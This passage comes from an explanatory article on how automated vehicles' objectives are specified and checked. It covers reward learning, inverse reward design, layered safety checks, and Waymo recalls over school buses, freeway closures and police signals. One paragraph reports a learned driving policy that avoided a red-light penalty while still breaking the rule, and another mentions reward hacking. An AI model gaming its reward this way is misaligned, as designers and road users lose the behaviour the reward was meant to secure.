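The preference changed with the task, and only two of the four tasks showed a significant difference when analyzed separately. In a task where a slow car ahead forced a lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and the average choice was less cautious than the students' own driving. One of them, watching a replay of their own driving, said the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

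Fifteen students choosing among four styles in a stationary simulator are a small basis for any general claim. Later results partly agree with theirs. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a system that learns a person's driving style and can then make it more or less aggressive. In its study, the style people preferred was related to their own style, their personality, and how similar to themselves they thought the car was. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, only some people preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to the traffic. Participants found it hard to tell the styles apart and generally gave their own style mediocre ratings.

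The rate of 10 seconds for half a metre describes what people do when they are driving. The same people might accept 15 seconds as passengers, or 8, and recordings of their driving can't show which.

### Preferences that the recordings miss

These studies asked people inside the car, so a learned reward includes the cyclist's preferences only as far as drivers care about them. Drivers do care somewhat, since a courtesy term helps explain recorded driving. Suppose a cyclist would want the driver to wait up to 40 seconds for the extra half metre, and drivers give the cyclist's wishes a quarter of the weight of their own. They will wait up to 10 seconds. They will wait just as long if the cyclist would want them to wait only 10 seconds and they give that wish full weight. The driving is the same in both cases, so a designer cannot use it to separate how much the cyclist minds from how much the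 driver cares. A designer who wanted to count both people equally would have to ask cyclists.

Children, and adults who cannot drive, leave no recordings as drivers at all, although many of them cross roads every day.

### Asking which drive is better

Learning from comparisons can include them, because judging a drive takes no driving skill. A person sees two drives and picks the better one, and the program looks for weights that explain the answers. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people pick the drive with the higher score most of the time, and more reliably when the gap is large:

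chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(score of B − score of A))

A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%.

If people never made mistakes, a few questions would be enough. Suppose they would wait somewhere between 0 and 60 seconds for the extra half metre. Asking whether they would wait 30 seconds halves the range, and six such answers narrow it to less than a second. But one careless answer rules out the half that contains the true value, and later questions never return to it. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such mistakes but needs many more answers.

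The usual procedure also needs drives for people to compare. Engineers train a policy on the current reward, record how it drives, collect more comparisons, correct the reward and train again. The comparisons have to include bad drives, which are expensive to simulate well and dangerous to record on a real road.

### Rewards from a plain description

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) presents Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that tries to specify a reward function without any driving. Knox also led the survey that produced the eight checks on driving rewards.

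EARS starts from a short description of the task and a list of what the machine can observe. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, hold a structured conversation that turns possible goals into a few measurable attributes, each with code to compute it and a plausible range. The program then invents drives by picking a random total for each attribute within its range, without checking whether such a drive is physically possible. It looks for the pair of drives whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far. The two drives differ in at most two attributes, which should make them easier to compare. A person or an automated judge picks the better drive, and the answers determine the attributes' weights.

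Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared EARS with direct prompting, where a language model reads a description and writes the whole reward. They used three tasks from the experiments of Pan and colleagues: pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a motorway simulation in which a program controls several automated cars. The aim was to recover a known reward, and the score measures how closely the recovered reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs matches the true reward's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

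The motorway test used one of two true rewards: a balance of speed, safe gaps and gentle acceleration, or average speed alone. A language model read one of two descriptions and made the comparisons for EARS. One description resembled what a careful person might write, and the other explained the trade-offs in far more detail.

| True reward | Description | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
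| Speed, gaps and smoothness | Realistic | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Speed, gaps and smoothness | Very detailed | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Average speed | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average speed | Very detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.27 means that the two rewards agree on about 64% of pairs of runs, when guessing would give 50%. Both methods therefore did badly when the reward involved a trade-off, though they did well otherwise. The failure is not general, since EARS scored 0.85 on one of the insulin rewards from the realistic description, against 0.27 for direct prompting. One possible reason for the failure is that the balanced reward gives nothing for a step with a collision, and the realistic description calls for a crashed attempt to earn nothing, which a weighted sum of totals cannot express.

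The reward that both methods recovered almost perfectly is average speed, the proxy that led larger networks to leave cars stranded on the ramp. The realistic description of that reward even allows an automated car to wait briefly on the ramp to prevent a jam. Under the balanced reward, a run in which all the traffic moves at the target speed until a crash halfway earns about 150 points, while one in which nothing moves earns 0. The balanced reward would therefore fail the same preference check as most of the published rewards in the survey.

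Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train a driving policy on the recovered rewards or collect the comparisons from people. They leave open whether people can sensibly compare drives that could never happen.

### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design uses the reward a designer writes as evidence about the true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) defines the problem as inferring the true reward from the written one, the environment it was meant for, and a set of possible rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption, that designers tend to choose a written reward because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment.

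Suppose an engineer tunes a car's reward on roads without cyclists and never adds a term for passing distance. A car that takes the reward literally will apply no penalty to close passes, while one that treats it as evidence of what the engineer wants will allow for a penalty, since any penalty would have worked equally well on those roads. If the possible penalties are 0, 10 and 100 points, all equally likely, and a close pass gains 20 points, then the pass is worth 20 − 36.7 = −16.7 points on average, so the car waits.

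*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this approach reduced reward hacking in experiments and made machines cautious in unfamiliar situations. A car that avoids everything its designer did not foresee may stop at every parade and fallen branch, so the designer would have to decide how much delay to accept for the added caution.

The method also depends on the set of possible rewards, and someone still has to choose the attributes those rewards can include. If no possible reward includes the cyclist's fright, the car cannot be uncertain about whether fright matters, and it will ignore fright as confidently as before.

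### Rewards that engineers still write

Designers often combine imitation with hand-written rewards. Even the self-play policy that learned its conventions from half an hour of human driving had a hand-written reward for arriving without a crash.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) lets the passenger, and no one else, choose between rewards. A language model turns a spoken request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop", and each command has its own hand-written reward. Driving at the speed limit earns 3 points a step under "fast" but 1.5 under "comfort", where the car also loses points for jerk.

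One term in these rewards does come from people. Braoui and colleagues took a curve of the following distances drivers kept in 1,341 recorded cases and gave the most points for the most common distances. The curve peaks at about 1.3 seconds behind the car in front. At 20 metres per second, that leaves roughly 20 metres of clear road, well under the 36 metres or more that RSS required at that speed for a 1-second response. The term rewards the distances drivers usually keep, whether or not careful drivers should keep them.

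The researchers needed several attempts to write a rule for red lights and pedestrian crossings. At first the car lost points if it failed to brake within a set distance. With long distances it stopped too early, and with shorter ones it learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rule. The researchers then placed an imaginary car at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red or someone was crossing, so that the car would stop as it would when following another car. They set the size of the penalties by trial, keeping the values that best balanced safety and efficient traffic in their simulator.

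## What this means for the design of automated vehicles

Designers can also put safeguards outside the weights, much as Braoui and colleagues did with their imaginary car. One way is to divide the driving among separate layers, so that a mistake in the objective does not directly determine how the car moves.

### Planner, check and safe stop

In a three-layer design, a planner scores possible paths with a control objective and picks the one with the best score. A separate check rejects that path if it breaks any of a few fixed limits. The check doesn't have to find the best path, so engineers can keep it simple enough to test thoroughly or even prove correct. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could serve as such a check. If the planner doesn't produce an acceptable path in time, a fallback brings the car to a safe stop.

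A car with nobody at the wheel needs this last layer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that, under the industry standard, the driving system should manage its own failures and stop the car safely.

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and its planner gives 12 points for pulling out in front of a faster car and 7 for staying behind the lorry. The safety check calculates that pulling out would leave 15 metres to the faster car, but its rule requires 30. It rejects the path, and the planner proposes the next one. The objective gave too little weight to the other driver's safety, but the check prevented the car from acting on that error.

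A check catches only errors that cross one of its limits, and a planner with a faulty objective tends to drive right up to them. Suppose the check requires at least a metre when passing a cyclist, and the planner gives the cyclist so little weight that any extra room lowers its score. The car will then pass at one metre every time, although the engineers meant the limit as the least they would tolerate. If the car's measurement of the gap has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, half of those passes are really closer than a metre. A planner that aimed for 1.2 metres would come that close about once in 44 passes. (These are invented figures, like those for the lorry.)

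| Error in the planner's objective | Does a check on distances catch it? | Does a safe stop help? |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions count too little | Yes, if the path leaves too small a gap | Yes, if no other path is acceptable |
| A cyclist's comfort counts too little | Only below the minimum distance | No |
| Delay counts too little, so the car never moves | No, because a stationary car rarely breaks a limit | No, the car has already stopped |
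| Two traffic duties are in the wrong order | Only if the check includes one of them | No |
| The objective leaves something out | Only if the check measures it | No |

The check also depends on what the car perceives. Suppose a planner chooses a dangerous path once every 10,000 km and the check misses one in 1,000 of these. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million km. But if half of the dangerous paths come from objects that the car's perception software didn't recognise, and the check uses the same software, it passes all of those paths. A dangerous path then gets through about once every 20,000 km.

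Stopping has its own risks, so someone has to decide when it is better than carrying on. If stopping in a motorway lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, and a safety check stops the vehicle whenever its planned path carries at least a 1 in 10,000 chance, stopping can be ten times as dangerous as continuing on that path.

Cars that stop can also harm people who are nowhere near them. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis stalled at the junctions. According to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, people had to retrieve at least 63 of them, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Whichever layer stopped the cars, they would not have broken a rule about distances.

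### A crossing with a hidden pedestrian

A layered design still needs a good objective in the planner, and specifying one takes a lot of work even for ordinary crossings. In *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, published in The Conversation, a philosopher who worked with Stanford's engineers recalls being surprised that lab meetings were spent on how a car should approach a crosswalk, a question that had seemed easy. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that the trolley problem distracts people from design choices in the car's mathematics that matter far more morally.

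In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018), Thornton, Lewis and colleagues designed a speed controller for a crossing where something blocks the car's view of pedestrians. They worked iteratively, using a modified form of value sensitive design, the method of Thornton's thesis.

In their first round, they modeled the crossing as a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, each action affects how likely different outcomes are, and each step carries a penalty or a reward. The car cannot see everything that matters, so it keeps a belief, here the probability that a pedestrian is crossing, and updates it as it sees more.

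Suppose a car starts with a 10% belief that somebody is standing behind a parked van. As it approaches, half of the hidden area comes into view, and nobody is there. The belief falls to

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

When the car has seen nine tenths of the area without finding a pedestrian, its belief that one is there is 1.1%. Slowing down gives the car more time to look and shortens its stopping distance, so a good policy may slow the car even when it turns out that no pedestrian is there.

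Thornton and colleagues computed the best policy with dynamic programming. This method starts at the end of the approach, where the best action is easy to find for every speed and belief, and works backwards one step at a time, using the results from later steps to solve each earlier one.

The method finds the best policy for whatever costs the designers put in, and value sensitive design is meant to tie those costs to the people involved. For a hidden crossing, the translation might look like this (the entries are an illustration, not the team's own list):

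| Who | What they value | A possible specification |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian behind the van | Not being hit | The car can always stop within the distance it can see |
| The same pedestrian | Not being frightened | The car slows early enough for the pedestrian to notice |
| Passenger | A smooth ride | The car brakes no harder than 3 m/s² |
| Passenger and drivers behind | Time | The car approaches as fast as the other lines allow |

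The lines of the table interact. Suppose the car can first see behind the van 10 metres before the crossing and takes half a second to respond. If it may brake at 8 m/s², it can approach at 33 km/h and still stop in time. If it must stay within the passenger's comfort limit, it has to approach at 23 km/h, which adds about a second and a half to the last 30 metres. The faster approach meets the first line and fails the second and third. A designer who finds this in the first round can revise the specification in the next. Ordinary trial-and-error tuning also goes in rounds, but it doesn't require anyone to write down beforehand what good driving means, or for whom.

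The closed-course test shows that a real car can drive with such a policy in real time. Because the test excluded the public, it can't show whether pedestrians and passengers would think the car's driving fits their values.

A real case of a hidden pedestrian happened on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the American road safety agency, a child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel hit the child. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. The crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

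HeadTopics reports that the car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. With a half-second response and hard braking, a car needs 7.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 3.5 metres from 10 mph. Driving 100 metres past a school takes 9 seconds longer at 10 mph than at 17 mph. The delay is probably worthwhile at eight in the morning and pointless at midnight, so the car's estimate of how likely it is that children are hidden nearby has to depend on the time and place. NHTSA is investigating the crash, and 17 mph may turn out to have been reasonable.

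### Stopping for a school bus, then moving off

American drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company wrote for NHTSA and which covers 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and moved off to clear the way.

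A hypothetical example shows how an old priority can go wrong after a change elsewhere in the software. Suppose the penalty for staying put is 20 points multiplied by the chance that the car is blocking the bus, and the penalty for driving past is 15. While the software estimates that chance at 10%, the penalty for staying is 2 points and the car waits. After an update raises the estimate to 80%, the penalty for staying is 16 points and the car drives past. The penalty for driving past was too low from the start, because only a penalty above 20 keeps the car waiting whatever the estimate. But engineers who tuned the weights by watching the car before the update would have had no reason to change it.

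Waymo changed its software so that getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus, and made other improvements around school buses. It reported that the systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars drove past the buses, and that no collisions occurred. A check that covered only collisions would therefore probably have found no fault with these cars.

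The first known case was on 22 September 2025, and the fix reached every affected car by 17 November. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026.

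Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. A citation also requires a camera or a police officer, and the months since March include the summer holiday. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. It also reports, from the filing, that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

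One of the later incidents has a public explanation. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's account is preliminary, but on these facts the car had stopped correctly and the agent was wrong. NHTSA still has to find out what caused the other incidents. Possible causes include the old priority, a failure to recognise the signals, and more wrong answers from remote staff.

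### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's other recall over priorities concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and two groups of incidents. In Phoenix in April 2026, cars entered planned construction zones six times because they did not recognise the ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or" a failure to recognise the zone.

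In Phoenix, the problem was perception. In the Bay Area, the "and/or" leaves the cause open, and it is still unclear from the remedy, because Waymo changed both perception and how the software prioritises construction zones. The new software recognises the zones better, gives them a more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. NHTSA's earlier letter about the recall mentioned only detecting the zones and keeping out of them, so anyone who read just the letter would have thought the problem was perception.

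A planner that multiplies probabilities by costs can make a bad decision because either number is wrong, and there may not be a single explanation for the error. Suppose a car is 30% sure that a lane is closed, entering a closed lane costs 50 points, and staying near some other hazard costs 20. Entering has an expected cost of 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, so the car enters. It would have stayed out if it had been 50% sure, which gives an expected cost of 25, or if entering a closed lane had cost 70 points, which gives 21. Engineers can correct the car's behaviour by changing either number, but they should still find out which one was unreasonable, because it will affect other situations too.

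Slowing down when unsure is a useful addition because, like a safe stop, it limits the harm whether the vehicle's belief or its cost function was wrong.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes the two incidents behind the order. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted its freeway driving in other states.

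On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, before it had finished a remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car news site's summary of the filing, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. So the June changes had not been enough, but it's unclear from the count whether perception or priority was still at fault.

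A recall over flooded roads is easier to classify because the cars detected the water but responded too weakly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars might "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable.

| Case | What the car recognised | What went wrong, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The stopped bus | Clearing the way came before staying stopped, after a change in prediction |
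| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A possible school bus with active signals | A remote agent gave the wrong answer |
| Other school buses after the fix | Unknown | Unknown |
| Phoenix construction zones, April 2026 | Not the closure signs | Perception |
| Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | Unclear | Priority, perception or both |
| Flooded roads, spring 2026 | Water that might be too deep | The response was too weak |

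### What a low crash rate can show

Waymo answers criticism of such incidents with its safety record. When it announced the school-bus recall, the company said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to HeadTopics. Both figures are Waymo's, but Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

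A falling crash rate is good evidence that the cars are getting better at not hitting things. It also rules out an objective as lax as the published reward functions under which a crash every kilometre would be acceptable. It is much weaker evidence that the cars' priorities are right, mainly because the school-bus error added nothing to the crash count. Waymo knew of 12 citations for that error and no collisions.

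Even an error that causes crashes can go unnoticed in the crash total. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, and a wrong priority affects its driving once every 100,000 miles and causes an injury crash one time in 1,000. Over 100 million miles, the fleet will have about 101 crashes instead of 100, while chance alone moves the total by about 10 either way. NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that pace, 100 million miles would take nearly a year, and the software would have changed many times by then.

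An overall injury rate also does not show who gets hurt. If human drivers would injure 60 car occupants and 40 cyclists over some distance, and automated cars would injure 10 occupants and 40 cyclists over the same distance, total injuries would fall by half but cyclists would be no safer. Waymo's figure for pedestrians is more informative because it isolates one group that bears risk without riding in the car.

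Average human crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, whom the British draft principles leave out when comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. An automated car is never drunk or distracted, so it can beat that average by a wide margin even if some of its priorities are wrong.

A better test of a priority is how often the car gets a particular situation right. For school buses, this would be the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars passed, divided by the number they met. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, but the rate can't be calculated without the number of encounters. The rate for human drivers might be worse. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, five were ordinary passenger cars, and four of those passed before the Waymo. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided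 on the recall. A parent would probably agree with the decision, since the law requires every driver to stop, whatever the others do.

### When a person overrules the car

Designers often rely on people to correct a car's mistakes, but the car still needs a rule for whom to obey and for how long. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. AutoSpies reports from the company's filing that passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo recalled its software over this too, and completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

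A human driver knows that an order to stop still holds when a lorry hides the officer. The designer of a controller has to store the order as a lasting constraint and decide what ends it. If only a new signal can end it, the car will wait forever once the officer has gone home. If the order lapses after five seconds, a lorry that blocks the view for six is enough to release the car.

Remote staff raise a different question. In the definition that the NTSB uses, remote assistance is information or advice, so the car still has to decide how much weight to give the answer. Suppose the car in Austin was 90% sure that the bus's signals were active, and remote agents answer wrongly one time in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

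0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3%

Saving perhaps half a minute does not justify driving past children at an 8% risk of being wrong. A second "No" from an agent who judged independently would lower that risk to about 0.1%. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture would not be independent, so a closer look or a short wait might help more than a second opinion.

A designer could have the car act at once on one person's advice to slow down or stop, but require confirmation before it ends a stop that its own sensors support. Confirmation causes some delay, which grows when many cars need help at the same time. The same distinction suits passengers' requests. A passenger who asks the car to slow down mostly gives up their own time, while one who asks it to hurry also puts people outside at risk, and those people have no control over the car.

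### Publishing the priorities

Waymo stated a priority plainly in both of its reports, but only after that priority had failed on the road. If the company had announced beforehand that its cars stay stopped for a school bus even when they are blocking it, Austin's school district could have checked that promise against recordings from the cameras its buses carry to catch drivers who pass.

*Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, another work on value sensitive design, argues that the values of the people affected matter especially when nobody can see how a machine decides. It proposes making a car's decisions less opaque by building them from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Publishing these would also help regulators. For example, the ten British safety principles are unranked, so a company that has had to rank them for its own cars could show the regulator its ranking.

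A list of weights would not be much use by itself. Outsiders can't tell what a collision weight of 100,000 means without knowing how the car estimates risk, and a policy trained on a simple reward may have no weights for passing distance or courtesy at all. Companies could instead publish what the car does when two goals conflict, in terms that other people can check:

| Situation | What a company could state | Who could check it |
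|---|---|---|
| A stopped school bus | The car stays until the signals are off, even if it is in the way | School districts with cameras on their buses |
| A van blocking the lane | How long the car waits, and what risk it accepts to cross the line | A test centre |
| Cones beside the lane | How sure the car must be that a lane is open before it enters | Highway authorities |
| Advice from remote staff | Whether one answer can end a stop | Regulators with access to the records |

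The second line gives an examiner roughly the information needed to calculate the indifference point, one of the eight checks on a reward, without seeing any code.

Companies have reasons to resist publishing the rules their vehicles follow. Competitors could copy the figures, and a lawyer could cite in court the risk a company had decided to accept. Pedestrians could take advantage of a published rule about yielding, though they can also learn it by watching the cars. Publishing a ranking and a few distances would reveal less than publishing the software, and a company that has weighed the risks carefully may be better able to defend them than one that has never written them down.

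Each statement would also need a new test whenever the software changes, even in a part that seems unrelated, as Waymo found after its August 2025 release.
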